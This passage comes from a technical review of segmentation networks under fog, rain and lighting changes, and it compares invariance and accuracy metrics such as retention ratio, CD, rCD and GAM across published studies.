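| WeatherProof | Nearly all | Agreement in real rain, fog and falling snow | Cars, people, or a known severity |
| Cross-season points | The linked pixels | Seasonal changes to fixed surfaces | Sky and anything that moves |

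Paired photographs can also be used to test an editor. An evaluator could use Gen4Seg to add rain to the clear image of a WeatherProof pair, then run the network on the clear image, the null edit, the edited rain and the real rainy photograph of the same scene. If the labels that change in the edited rain are mostly the ones that change in the real rain, the editor is a credible substitute for that condition. This test would need no true labels, and it would avoid the weakness of comparing edited Cityscapes with ACDC, which show different streets. The clear partner images in ACDC would allow a similar test for night, on roads and buildings.

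## What have direct comparisons of networks found?

The most detailed direct comparison comes from Hernández-Cámara and colleagues at the University of València. They ran a U-Net and a second U-Net with four added layers on the modified Cityscapes images described earlier, and measured how much each network's predictions changed. They also scored both networks against the true labels, so we can compare prediction agreement with accuracy.

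### Dividing each response by the activity around it

The added layers carry out divisive normalization, a calculation that neuroscientists use to describe how neurons in the visual cortex adapt to their surroundings. If $z$ is a response inside the network, the layer replaces it with

$$y = \frac{z}{\beta + \sum_s \gamma_s |z_s|}$$

where the sum runs over the responses $z_s$ at and around the same position, in every feature channel. Training sets the constant $\beta$ and the weights $\gamma_s$.

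Suppose $\beta$ is 10, $z$ is 10 and the weighted sum is 40. The output is 10/(10 + 40), or 0.20. If stronger light doubles all the responses, the output becomes 20/(10 + 80), or 0.22, an increase of only 11%. If $\beta$ were 1,000, the output would nearly double. In the deeper layers of the trained networks, $\beta$ was smaller relative to the weights, so those layers normalize more strongly.

Fog is harder to compensate for, because it adds light as well as weakening contrast. In fog with a transmission of 0.6 and an airlight of 200, two neighbouring pixels with values of 40 and 60 become 104 and 116. The added light contributes 80 to both, so a filter that subtracts one pixel from the other cancels it, and only the loss of contrast remains, with the difference shrinking from 20 to 12. Normalization can then make up for most of that loss. For example, if a response of 10 with a weighted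 sum of 40 becomes a response of 6 with a sum of 24, the normalized output drops from 0.20 to 0.18, a fall of 12% instead of the 40% without normalization.

This works only after the network has applied such filters, so the first of the four layers, which acts on the raw colour values, shouldn't help much against fog on its own. Hernández-Cámara, Laparra and Malo (2022), in *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation with application in cityscapes dataset*, tested a U-Net with that layer alone. Its IoU with the true labels was lower than the plain U-Net's in low fog (0.63 against 0.65) and middle fog (0.52 against 0.55), and higher only in high fog (0.42 against 0.39). The U-Net with all four layers had a higher IoU than the plain one in every condition.

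The extra layers increase the network's trainable parameters by only 1.8%, from 2,749,902 to 2,798,482, according to Hernández Cámara's doctoral thesis, *Perceptual Alignment in Artificial Vision* (2025). Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain any large difference between the two networks.

### How much did the predictions change?

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues trained each network ten times, with ten different random seeds, on 2,675 Cityscapes images taken in clear weather. Neither network saw any fog in training. These are the IoU scores between the predictions on the original and modified images:

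| Change | Plain U-Net | With divisive normalization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fog | 0.766 | 0.826 | 0.060 |
| Middle fog | 0.621 | 0.714 | 0.093 |
| High fog | 0.478 | 0.609 | 0.131 |
| Luminance × 0.6 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.042 |
| Luminance × 1.4 | 0.848 | 0.886 | 0.038 |
| Achromatic contrast × 0.6 | 0.649 | 0.786 | 0.137 |
| Achromatic contrast × 1.4 | 0.793 | 0.832 | 0.039 |
| Chromatic contrast × 0.6 | 0.842 | 0.844 | 0.002 |
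| Chromatic contrast × 1.4 | 0.848 | 0.887 | 0.039 |
| Coloured light, hue angle 0° | 0.464 | 0.800 | 0.336 |
| Coloured light, 72° | 0.751 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| Coloured light, 162° | 0.517 | 0.562 | 0.045 |
| Coloured light, 252° | 0.657 | 0.772 | 0.115 |
| Coloured light, 343° | 0.365 | 0.753 | 0.388 |

The normalized network has the higher agreement in all 14 rows, though the two are practically equal for reduced chromatic contrast. The differences are largest for light at 343° and 0°, neighbouring hues on the reddish side of the colour diagram if the angles follow the usual convention. At 162°, on nearly the opposite side, the difference is only 0.045. A red light strengthens the red channel across the whole image, and dividing by the surrounding activity could undo much of that, but by the same reasoning the difference at 162° should also be large. The published scores also list the light's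 hue without its saturation, so it's unclear whether the plain network's 0.365 comes from something like a sunset or from light that never occurs on a street.

The paper concludes that the layers make networks "invariant under many image changes". This is too strong for a network whose agreement in high fog is 0.609. The scores show only that the network is more invariant than the plain U-Net.

It is also unclear how the IoU combines the classes. The plain U-Net's accuracy in clear weather, 0.75, would be surprisingly good for a mean over classes. BiSeNetV2, a slightly larger network built for fast segmentation, gets 0.691 on Cityscapes in the tests by Leta and colleagues. A more likely reading is that the score pools the pixels of all classes before dividing. If a share $a$ of the pixels keep their label, the intersections then add up to $a$ and the unions to $2-a$, so that

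$$\text{pooled IoU} = \frac{a}{2-a}$$

On this reading, the plain network keeps the same label for 65% of pixels in high fog, and the normalized network does so for 76%. Large classes such as road would dominate both figures.

Small objects probably have little effect on the results anyway. In the 2022 preprint, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues cropped the images and shrank them to 96 × 256 pixels, an eighth of their original scale, so a pedestrian 24 pixels wide becomes 3 pixels wide. The later study also trained one network of each type at full resolution and found a similar accuracy gain in clear weather (0.73 to 0.76), but there are no agreement scores for those networks.

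### Does invariance explain the gain in accuracy?

The normalized network was also more accurate:

| Condition | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, normalized | Agreement, plain | Agreement, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| Low fog | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.766 | 0.826 |
| Middle fog | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.621 | 0.714 |
| High fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.478 | 0.609 |

The accuracy scores are IoU with the true labels, averaged over the ten training runs. In clear weather, agreement is 1 by definition.

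Hernández-Cámara and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as growing with the fog, from 2.7% in clear weather to 22.5% in high fog. Part of that growth comes from dividing by an ever smaller score. The absolute gain rises from 0.02 to 0.08 by middle fog and then stays about the same. (The printed 22.5% would fit a gain of 0.09, so one of the figures may be slightly off.)

They conclude that "these gains come from making the models with Divisive Normalization more invariant". The scores are compatible with this but don't establish it, because adding the layers changed both agreement and accuracy, and no experiment varied one while holding the other fixed. The layers might help the network learn better features, which would raise accuracy everywhere, including in clear weather, where invariance to fog plays no part. Better accuracy can then raise agreement, since two predictions that are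 both mostly right must mostly match.

To examine the mechanism, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fed the trained layers 3 × 3 patches, varying the central value against a black, grey or white surround. A brighter surround reduced the response to the centre, as the formula requires, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. The trained layers therefore adapt to surrounding values, but this test can't show whether that adaptation is what keeps the car labelled "car" in fog.

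The study's own data would allow a better test. The layers lowered accuracy in one small region of very highly saturated lights, which Hernández Cámara identifies as blue in his thesis. If invariance explains the gains, agreement should also be lower there. Another test would be to compare the plain network's ten training runs, which share the same architecture. If the runs with higher agreement in fog are also more accurate in fog, the explanation becomes more credible, although better features could still cause both.

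One could vary invariance directly by adding a penalty for inconsistent predictions during training. *COD10K-C* (2026), a study of networks that find camouflaged objects, penalizes the difference between the predictions on a clean image and a corrupted copy, with less weight on pixels where the network predicts a likely error. The penalty has a weight of 0.2 in the total training loss, which also includes an ordinary segmentation loss on the corrupted copy. Someone could train the plain U-Net on clear and foggy images with the penalty's weight set to 0, 0.2 and 1, and keep everything else the same. All three networks would be trained on the same foggy images, so any difference in accuracy would come from the penalty.

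### Training on fog instead

A control experiment in the València study weakens the case for the architecture. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also trained both networks on clear images together with their foggy versions at all three densities.

| Test images | Plain, clear training | Normalized, clear training | Plain, fog training | Normalized, fog training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
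| Low fog | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Middle fog | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| High fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Real night | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

With foggy training images, the plain network drops only from 0.78 in clear air to 0.77 in high fog, and the layers add about 0.01. At least by this measure, anyone who can simulate the weather they expect gains far more from training on the simulated images than from adding the layers.

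The test fog came from the same simulation, at the same three densities, as the training fog, so the network may have learned to deal with that particular fog. It seems to have learned something broader as well, because fog training raised the plain network's accuracy on real night photographs by 0.10, twice as much as the layers did. Some of this gain may come from more training rather than from fog, because the mixture has four times as many images as the clear set.

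The layers don't need foggy images, which is an advantage for conditions that nobody thought to simulate. Even in networks trained with fog, they raised accuracy on computer-generated CARLA scenes from 0.58 to 0.67. In networks trained on CARLA images, they helped most at high luminance rather than low. The layers seem to help most where the test images differ from the training images, whether darker or brighter.

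The paper reports accuracy but not agreement for the fog-trained networks. Some of their predicted labels may still change in fog, as in the example of the car where the errors move between the roof and the wheels.

### How certain are the differences?

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues give no spread for the agreement scores. Their accuracy scores are means over ten training runs, but they don't say whether the agreement scores are also means or come from one network of each type. All 14 rows favour the normalized network, but the rows are far from independent because they involve the same networks and many of the same street scenes. The 1 in 16,384 chance of getting 14 heads from 14 fair coin tosses therefore doesn't apply to them.

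A proper estimate would start from the agreement of both networks on each image. Some streets are difficult for any network, and that variation cancels out if one subtracts the two scores image by image. Here are five invented images:

| Image | Plain | Normalized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
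| 5 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

The average difference is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.005. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary from one sample of streets to another. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.11, so a difference that appears in every image would look like noise.

With real data, resampling gives an interval without assuming a particular distribution. From 100 test images, one draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If the score pools pixel counts over the test set, the counts have to be pooled again for each draw.

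Resampling should draw whole images, because when a network misses a car in fog, it misses all of the car's pixels together. A hundred images of 96 × 256 pixels contain about 2.5 million pixels. If each pixel were an independent observation, an agreement of 0.8 would have a standard error of 0.0003. If agreement varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.015, nearly 60 times as large. Versions of the same scene aren't independent either, so they should be drawn together. The 12,000 images under coloured lights show only 100 scenes. Images from the same drive also share streets and daylight, so resampling whole drives would be even more cautious, provided there are enough of them.

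These results describe two particular trained networks. Conclusions about the architecture also depend on how much the results change when the same network is trained again from another random seed. In the València group's 2022 preprint, where the scores appear to come from a single training run per network, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues reported clear-weather scores of 0.73 for the plain network and 0.78 for the normalized one. When the group averaged over ten runs, the scores were 0.75 and 0.77, reducing the gain from 0.05 to 0.02.

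Suppose that agreement varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that each network has ten runs. The 95% interval for the difference between their means is then about ±0.02, which leaves 13 of the 14 differences clearly above zero. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval is about ±0.05, and six of the 14 could be due to chance, including both luminance changes. The results for middle and high fog, reduced achromatic contrast and reddish light would survive either way. If the published scores come from one run each, the second case is worse, with an interval of about ±0.14, and only the two reddish lights remain. (This takes the standard deviation as known, since a single run can't provide one.)

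Ten trained networks of each type already exist, so measuring how much results vary within each type would only require running them on the modified images. Each round of resampling could draw both networks and images at random, to account for the uncertainty from both.

### Feature drift in LiDSeg

Leta and colleagues use the same definition of invariance but measure it inside the network. Their method, LiDSeg, attaches a second branch to a segmentation network. During training on Foggy Cityscapes, the branch receives a foggy image, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the clear original from the branch's features. This favors features that preserve the scene but not the fog. After training, the segmentation network uses the branch's features directly, without the decoder.

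Feature drift is the average distance between the features of each foggy scene and those of its clear version. For BiSeNetV2 in fog with a visibility of about 150 metres, the drift was 0.343 for the ordinary network and 0.186 with LiDSeg, a reduction of 46%. This is a paired comparison of the kind described above, and the drift was lower in every validation scene, so it is very unlikely that a few easy streets produced the result by chance.

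The meaning of the 46% is less certain. The two networks' distances can't be compared unless their features are on a common scale, and Leta and colleagues don't say whether they were. They also don't say which layer the features come from. LiDSeg's prediction agreement is unknown because they don't report how many labels changed between the clear and foggy versions, although they had both predictions.

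With LiDSeg, BiSeNetV2 drops from 76.7% mIoU in clear air to 74.2% in dense fog, whereas the ordinary BiSeNetV2 drops from 69.1% to 54.2%. LiDSeg trains on fog, so the fairer comparison is with a network that also does. Leta and colleagues widened BiSeNetV2 to the same size as the LiDSeg version and trained it on the same sequence of fog densities, without LiDSeg's second branch. It still fell 13.5 points, from 70.4% to 56.9%. DDRNet, another fast network, lost 20.4 points under the same treatment.

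This is hard to reconcile with the València control, in which a plain U-Net trained on fog lost only 0.01. The two groups used different networks, image sizes and probably different versions of IoU. Shrinking the images removes many of the small, distant objects that fog hides first, and a pooled score would give the remaining ones little weight. Leta and colleagues also trained on the three fog densities one after another instead of mixing them. None of these differences obviously explains a gap of 12 points or more, and finding the cause would require training the same network with both procedures. Until that is done, neither result reliably shows what fog training alone can achieve.

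Leta and colleagues come closer than the València study to isolating the effect of one component, the reconstruction task. They trained a version of LiDSeg with the same branch and the same number of parameters but without that task. Its mIoU averaged 66.7% over the three fog densities, compared with 75.4% for the full method, so the task adds 8.7 percentage points with the architecture unchanged. However, they report feature drift only for the full method and the ordinary network. If this version's drift, like its accuracy, fell between theirs, that would support the idea that stable features produce the accuracy. If its drift were as low as the full method's, the reconstruction task must help in some other way.

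### Larger models

All the networks in these comparisons are small by current standards. The València U-Nets have fewer than 3 million parameters, and BiSeNetV2 with LiDSeg has 5.2 million. A brief search in October 2026 found no study that reports agreement between predictions on original and weather-altered images for a recent large segmentation model. Such a study may exist, but studies usually report accuracy instead.

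*On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) tests Segment Anything, a large model from Meta that outlines objects without naming them, under 15 corruptions, including snow, frost and fog, at five severities. The study must be scoring predictions against reference masks, because the foreground IoU on the unmodified images is 0.911, and comparing the model's predictions on those images with themselves would give exactly 1. With almost no extra work, the same experiment could also measure agreement between predictions on the original and modified images. One would give the model the same prompt in both images, such as a point on a car, and compute the IoU between the two outlines it returns.

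## What does a drop in accuracy reveal about invariance?

Most studies of weather and lighting score each of a network's two predictions against the true labels and report how much accuracy the network lost. They don't compare the two predictions with each other. Such results exist for dozens of networks, so it would be useful to know how well they can substitute for a measurement of invariance.

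If the scene and the true labels stay the same and accuracy falls, some of the network's labels must have changed, and the size of the drop sets a minimum for how many. But a small drop, or none at all, doesn't show that few labels changed, because corrected errors can offset new ones, as with the car in fog.

### Five scores for the same results

Let $A$ be a network's accuracy on the original images, usually its mIoU, and $A_c$ its accuracy on images modified by a change $c$, averaged over severities. Both are fractions between 0 and 1. The superscript "ref" marks the same quantities for a reference network.

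| Score | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | $A - A_c$ | Low |
| Retention ratio | $A_c / A$ | High |
| Corruption Degradation (CD) | $(1 - A_c) \,/\, (1 - A_c^{\text{ref}})$ | Low |
| Relative Corruption Degradation (rCD) | $(A - A_c) \,/\, (A^{\text{ref}} - A_c^{\text{ref}})$ | Low |
| Generalization Ability Measure (GAM) | Lowest accuracy over all types of change, at one severity | High |

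Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) use the retention ratio for image classifiers and call it a robustness score in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*. CD is the segmentation version of the corruption error described earlier. Kamann and Rother adapted rCD from Hendrycks and Dietterich in the same way. GAM comes from *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a large benchmark of segmentation networks and object detectors.

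CD and GAM don't include $A$, so they measure accuracy in bad conditions rather than the change from good ones. For a single type of change, CD ranks networks by their accuracy on the modified images, and rCD ranks them by their absolute drop in accuracy.

The reference network starts to matter once someone averages over several types of change, because it determines how much weight each type gets. In Kamann and Rother's benchmark, an imitation of real lens blur lowers the mIoU of the reference network, ICNet, by only 0.7 points. The same blur lowers DilatedNet's mIoU by 7.5 points, which gives DilatedNet an rCD of 1,118% for this one change. Kamann and Rother therefore leave this lens blur out of their averages. A faint haze that hardly affected the reference network would distort an average in the same way.

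### Two networks in opposite order

Kamann and Rother's results for brightness changes are several years old, but they show clearly how the scores can conflict. FCN8s-VGG16 is based on Long and colleagues' network. The other two are versions of DeepLabv3+, a later design, one with a ResNet-50 backbone and one with a MobileNet-V2 backbone.

| Network | Original mIoU | mIoU after brightening | Drop | Retention ratio | CD | rCD |
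|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN8s-VGG16 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 13.4 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 58.2 | 18.4 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| MobileNet-V2 (reference) | 72.0 | 51.7 | 20.3 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |

The mIoU values are the published averages over five severities. The other columns are calculated from those averages, because Kamann and Rother used different reference networks for the two families. ResNet-50 has the better CD, but FCN8s has the better drop, retention ratio and rCD. Similarly, in the published scores that use ICNet as the reference, PSPNet has a better CD than FCN8s (67.1% against 79.2%) but a worse rCD (73.5% against 54.0%).

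ResNet-50 is the better choice for a car because it labels the brightened street more accurately. FCN8s loses less accuracy, partly because it was less accurate to begin with. Neither comparison shows which network's predictions changed less, because errors can move from one pixel to another without affecting accuracy, and FCN8s has more errors that could move.

A drop in mIoU is also a poor guide to how many pixels changed label. Cityscapes has 19 scored classes, so if FCN8s stopped predicting four classes of average IoU and its IoU on the others stayed the same, its mIoU would fall by about 14.0 points, close to its actual drop of 13.4. If those four classes were small objects such as traffic lights and riders, and together covered 1% of the pixels, the network would still give 99% of the pixels the same label.

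Even the absolute drop and the retention ratio can rank networks differently. Under Kamann and Rother's fog corruption, ICNet's mIoU falls from 65.9 to 27.3 and PSPNet's from 78.8 to 34.4. ICNet has the smaller drop, 38.6 points against 44.4, but PSPNet keeps the larger share of its accuracy, 0.44 against 0.41. This is largely because a network can't lose more points than it started with, which limits the drop of weak networks more than that of strong ones when changes are severe.

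### How a worse network gets a better score

Kamann and Rother also retrained DeepLabv3+ with parts removed. One of these parts, ASPP, combines information from several scales of the image. With the Xception-71 backbone, the full network's accuracy falls from 78.6 to 58.7 when contrast is reduced. Without ASPP, it falls from 73.9 to 56.2. That drop is 17.7 points instead of 19.9, and the published rCD is 88.8%. Someone who read that figure as a measure of robustness would favor removing ASPP, even though the network is more accurate with it on both sets of images.

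Training methods can produce the same effect in real weather. Yin and colleagues report results for HRNet, a convolutional network trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC's photographs of rain, fog, snow and night. Both augmentation methods below alter the visual style of the training images. The retention ratios are calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Cityscapes mIoU | Average ACDC mIoU | Retention ratio |
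|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.47 | 41.48 | 0.59 |
| StyleMix | 57.40 | 37.04 | 0.65 |
| ISSA | 70.30 | 50.05 | 0.71 |

StyleMix makes the network worse on Cityscapes and worse on average in bad conditions, but raises its retention ratio, because the denominator shrinks faster than the numerator. ISSA leaves accuracy on Cityscapes almost unchanged and adds 8.6 points in bad conditions, so every score improves. (These ratios also include the difference between German and Swiss streets, which all three networks face alike.)

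A more recent case from Yin and colleagues' own benchmark shows the opposite. They trained Mask2Former, a transformer, with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image. On Pascal photographs with edited weather, mIoU rose from 85.30 to 87.03. On the null edits, which pass through the same editor with no change requested, it rose from 87.52 to 91.58. The retention ratio for weather therefore fell from 0.975 to 0.950, although the network became more accurate in both conditions.

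The denominators are in some doubt because the paper reports 87.52 for two different sets of images. The main results give the plain Mask2Former 88.07 on the unedited Pascal validation images and 87.52 on the null edits, but elsewhere the paper lists 87.52 and 91.58 as scores on the unedited images. If 91.58 does belong to the unedited images, the comparable ratios are 0.969 and 0.950, and the order is the same.

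In this case, the lower ratio could reflect a real loss of invariance. Suppose the plain network labels a distant cow "horse" in both clear weather and snow. After AugMix training, it labels the cow correctly in clear weather but still labels it "horse" in snow. Accuracy has improved, but invariance has fallen because the prediction now changes with the weather. Other explanations fit the same numbers, and only comparing the clear-weather and snow predictions could distinguish between them.

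Yin and colleagues conclude that AugMix and three other augmentation methods all fail to improve robustness to changes of appearance. Their evidence is a retention ratio averaged over edits to colour, material, weather and style. With AugMix, this ratio falls from 0.89 to 0.84. But average mIoU over the four kinds of edit hardly changes, from 77.8 to 77.5, so nearly all of the fall comes from the network's higher score on the null edits. The average also combines gains on edited weather and style with a loss of 4.7 points on objects with an edited material, such as a bus that seems to be made of wood. The conclusion that AugMix fails is therefore too harsh for someone interested only in weather.

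### A retention ratio of 1

Laugros and colleagues warn that an untrained network that gives random answers would count as completely robust under their score. Its accuracy is equally low on original and modified images, so its retention ratio is 1. They therefore check that two networks have similar accuracy on the original images before comparing their ratios.

The segmentation network that labels everything "road" has a retention ratio of 1, and its predictions are exactly the same in any weather. A network that draws a fresh random label for each pixel from the 19 Cityscapes classes also has a ratio of 1, but two sets of its predictions for the same scene would match on only about 5% of pixels. Both networks also get a perfect score of 0 for absolute drop and rCD, so none of these three measures can distinguish complete invariance from almost none. CD and GAM do better here, but only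 because they reward accuracy. With an mIoU of 2.1%, the "road" network has a CD of 2.03 for brightness if MobileNet-V2 is the reference, about twice as bad as MobileNet-V2 itself.

Two models with the same retention ratio can have different accuracies after an environmental change, even if their original accuracies differ only modestly. Laugros and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 classifier in the ordinary way and another with TLAT, a method that adds training images altered to mislead the network. Both have a retention ratio of 0.78 under the brightness change. The ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 73.3% to about 57%, and the TLAT classifier's falls from 69.4% to about 54%.

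Some differences in the ratio are too large to come from the denominator. Training with TLAT lowers the ordinary classifier's ratio from 0.48 to 0.15 in fog but raises it from 0.41 to 0.56 under motion blur. A method can therefore make a classifier steadier under one change and far less steady under another, and an average over many types of change may hide a failure in fog.

Kamann and Rother's comparison of two versions of the Xception-71 network meets Laugros and colleagues' condition almost exactly. One version uses ASPP, and the other replaces it with the Dense Prediction Cell, a module found by an automatic search that maximised accuracy on unmodified images. The two versions have nearly the same original accuracy, so their drops in accuracy are easy to compare.

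| Version | Original | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ASPP | 78.6 | 68.0 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 18.8 |
| With Dense Prediction Cell | 78.8 | 64.8 | 59.4 | 64.0 | 14.4 |

Under the brightness change, the searched module loses 14.0 points and ASPP loses 10.6. In snow, the searched module ends up 4.4 points lower than ASPP, while under contrast and fog the two differ little. Kamann and Rother suspect that the search overfitted to unmodified images. They trained each version of the network once, so part of the differences may come from the random start of training, but the searched module also did worse under most changes with several other backbones. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of module affects how well accuracy holds up in bright light. A difference in agreement would also be most worth measuring in comparisons like this one, because differences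 in original accuracy no longer confound them.

### Do more accurate networks lose less?

Kamann and Rother's main benchmark covers 19 types of change, three datasets and almost 400,000 images. They found that within the DeepLabv3+ family, robustness mostly rose with accuracy on unmodified images, by both CD and rCD. For classifiers, by contrast, rCD had usually stayed roughly constant as accuracy improved. There were exceptions within the DeepLabv3+ family, such as the ResNet backbones on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes.

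Their averages include blur, noise and image compression, which aren't environmental changes, so the following table uses only brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow on Cityscapes. Its averages, drops and ratios are calculated from the published mIoU scores.

| Network | Original | Average over five changes | Drop | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepLabv3+ with:** | | | | |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 0.49 |
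| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 40.7 | 35.9 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 40.7 | 36.4 | 0.53 |
| Xception-41 | 77.8 | 43.4 | 34.4 | 0.56 |
| Xception-65 | 78.4 | 46.3 | 32.1 | 0.59 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 32.6 | 0.58 |
| **Other networks:** | | | | |
| ICNet | 65.9 | 23.7 | 42.2 | 0.36 |
| FCN8s-VGG16 | 66.7 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 0.48 |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 30.3 | 38.3 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-38 | 77.5 | 39.8 | 37.7 | 0.51 |
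| PSPNet | 78.8 | 34.2 | 44.6 | 0.43 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 50.1 | 30.8 | 0.62 |

Within DeepLabv3+, the finding still holds when only changes in light and weather are counted. The Xception backbones start with higher accuracy than MobileNet-V2 and lose less of it, so they do better on every score of change. The other networks show no such pattern. PSPNet and GSCNN are only 2.1 points apart on the original images, but PSPNet loses the most accuracy of any network in the table and GSCNN loses the least. Kamann and Rother mostly used published versions of these networks, which other groups had trained in their own ways, so the difference in their losses may come from training as much as from architecture.

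Every network loses at least 30 points on average, so none is close to invariant across this set of changes. The changes are severe, and the loss is uneven. Kamann and Rother note that the networks cope well with the first levels of brightness and contrast changes. It is still unknown how many predicted labels changed, and whether GSCNN's changed least.

### The worst case

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports results for 76 trained segmentation networks. It tests them on image changes using the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich at severity 3, and GAM is a network's lowest mIoU across these corruptions. The benchmark also includes adversarial attacks, which have little to do with weather.

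Taking the worst case makes sense for safety, but the result depends on which changes are in the set, and only five of the 15 concern light or weather. Kamann and Rother's results show how much this can matter, although their set is slightly different and their scores are averages over severities. GSCNN's lowest score is 2.6, under a type of noise, and ICNet's is 6.3, in snow, so ICNet would rank higher on the worst case alone. But GSCNN scores higher on all five changes of light and weather, including brightness (75.9 against 41.0) and fog (67.9 against 27.3). Its minimum over those five is 12.4, which would rank it above ICNet.

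The minimum may also come from a different change for each network, as it does here, so two GAM scores don't necessarily come from the same test. GAM still averages over images and classes, despite the name "worst case", so a network with a fairly good GAM can fail completely on a particular foggy street.

Among the benchmark's 76 networks, those with higher original accuracy tend to have a higher GAM. The main discussion describes this as "some correlation", while the summary describes it as a strong one. We can infer little about invariance from even a strong correlation. Suppose three networks with original scores of 30, 40 and 50 all keep 40% of their accuracy in the worst case. Their GAMs are 12, 16 and 20, which correlate perfectly with the original scores. But the retention ratio is the same for all three, and the most accurate network has the largest drop.

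A similar caution applies to the criticism in the benchmark that GAM has improved more slowly than accuracy on original images as new networks appeared. If the retention ratio stays at 0.4, a gain of 10 points on original images adds only 4 points in the worst case. GAM would then improve more slowly even if networks had become no less stable. The criticism is still fair as a statement about safety, because safety on the road depends on the accuracy that remains.

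In the benchmark's tests on ADE20K, networks with transformer backbones have clearly higher GAMs than those with convolutional ones. The number of parameters matters less, correlating moderately with original accuracy and more weakly with GAM. InternImage generalises better than the other networks but still loses a good deal of accuracy under the corruptions. The benchmark doesn't report agreement between predictions on the original and modified images, so its results can't show whether transformers also change fewer labels.

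### Open-vocabulary networks

Of the 13 networks Yin and colleagues tested, four are convolutional, four are transformers with a fixed list of classes, and five are open-vocabulary networks, which accept class names as text and have learned from much larger collections of images. They conclude that the open-vocabulary networks are the most robust to changes of appearance, followed by the other transformers. Their main score again combines weather with colour, material and style, so the next table gives each group's average for the weather edits alone, calculated from their published scores.

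| Group | Pascal: null edit → weather | Retention ratio | COCO: null edit → weather | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 75.7 → 70.5 | 0.93 | 37.1 → 30.0 | 0.81 |
| Transformer, fixed classes | 82.2 → 78.8 | 0.96 | 44.3 → 38.6 | 0.87 |
| Open-vocabulary | 89.9 → 87.6 | 0.97 | 49.0 → 42.6 | 0.87 |

The open-vocabulary networks are the most accurate in edited weather on both datasets. On COCO, however, they keep no larger a share of their original accuracy than the transformers with fixed classes. Segmenter, a fixed-class transformer from 2021, keeps the largest share there, 0.90. On Pascal, the open-vocabulary networks have a small lead, but it depends partly on X-Decoder, whose identical scores on the null edit and the weather edit may be a copying error. Without X-Decoder, the group's share drops from 0.974 to 0.967, compared with 0.959 for the other transformers.

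The convolutional networks lose more accuracy, but they differ from the transformers in several ways, and we can't tell from the scores which differences account for the larger drop. Yin and colleagues point out that transformers relate distant parts of an image more directly, often train on more data before they learn to segment, and tend to have more parameters. Three of the four convolutional networks use ResNet-50, a fairly small backbone.

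How much the results reveal about invariance also depends on the dataset. CATSeg, an open-vocabulary network, scores 93.7 on Pascal's null edits and 91.6 in edited weather. With so few errors in either condition, its two sets of predictions can't differ much, at least on the pixels that Gen4Seg's filter keeps. On COCO, the same network scores 50.6 and 44.6. It keeps 88% of its accuracy, but both sets of predictions contain enough errors that many labels could have changed without affecting the score.

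## How can invariance be separated from accuracy?

If a network is right on nearly every pixel in both conditions, as CATSeg is on Pascal, its two predictions can't differ much. The same reasoning gives exact limits for any pair of accuracies. Comparing both predictions with the true labels sorts the pixels into five groups:

| Group | Share of pixels | Label unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | $r$ | Yes |
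| Right, then wrong | $l$ | No |
| Wrong, then right | $g$ | No |
| Wrong both times, same label | $w$ | Yes |
| Wrong both times, different labels | $v$ | No |

In an example image from Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, the plain U-Net labels a car "vegetation" when the contrast is low. If it labelled the car correctly in the original image, those pixels changed from right to wrong. If a network instead mistakes a car for a bus in clear air and for a wall in fog, the label changes but is wrong both times.

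Let $a$ be the pixel accuracy on the original image, $b$ the pixel accuracy on the modified image, and $S$ the pixel agreement. Then

$$a = r + l, \qquad b = r + g, \qquad S = r + w$$

The five shares add up to 1, so the share of pixels whose label changes is $1 - S = l + g + v$. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) makes the same split for pairs of classifiers from an ensemble, which disagree either because exactly one is right or because both give different wrong answers.

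The loss of accuracy is $a - b = l - g$. Its size can't exceed $l + g$, which in turn can't exceed $1 - S$. In the other direction, every pixel whose label changes is wrong in at least one of the two images, so $1 - S$ can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, $(1-a) + (1-b)$. Rearranging both statements gives

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

If both accuracies are 0.9, agreement can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7, agreement is between 0.6 and 0.8. The drop proves that at least 20% of the pixels changed their label. Equal accuracies, on the other hand, don't prove that any pixel kept its label for the right reason, or that the labels stayed the same at all. These invented cases show what can happen to the errors:

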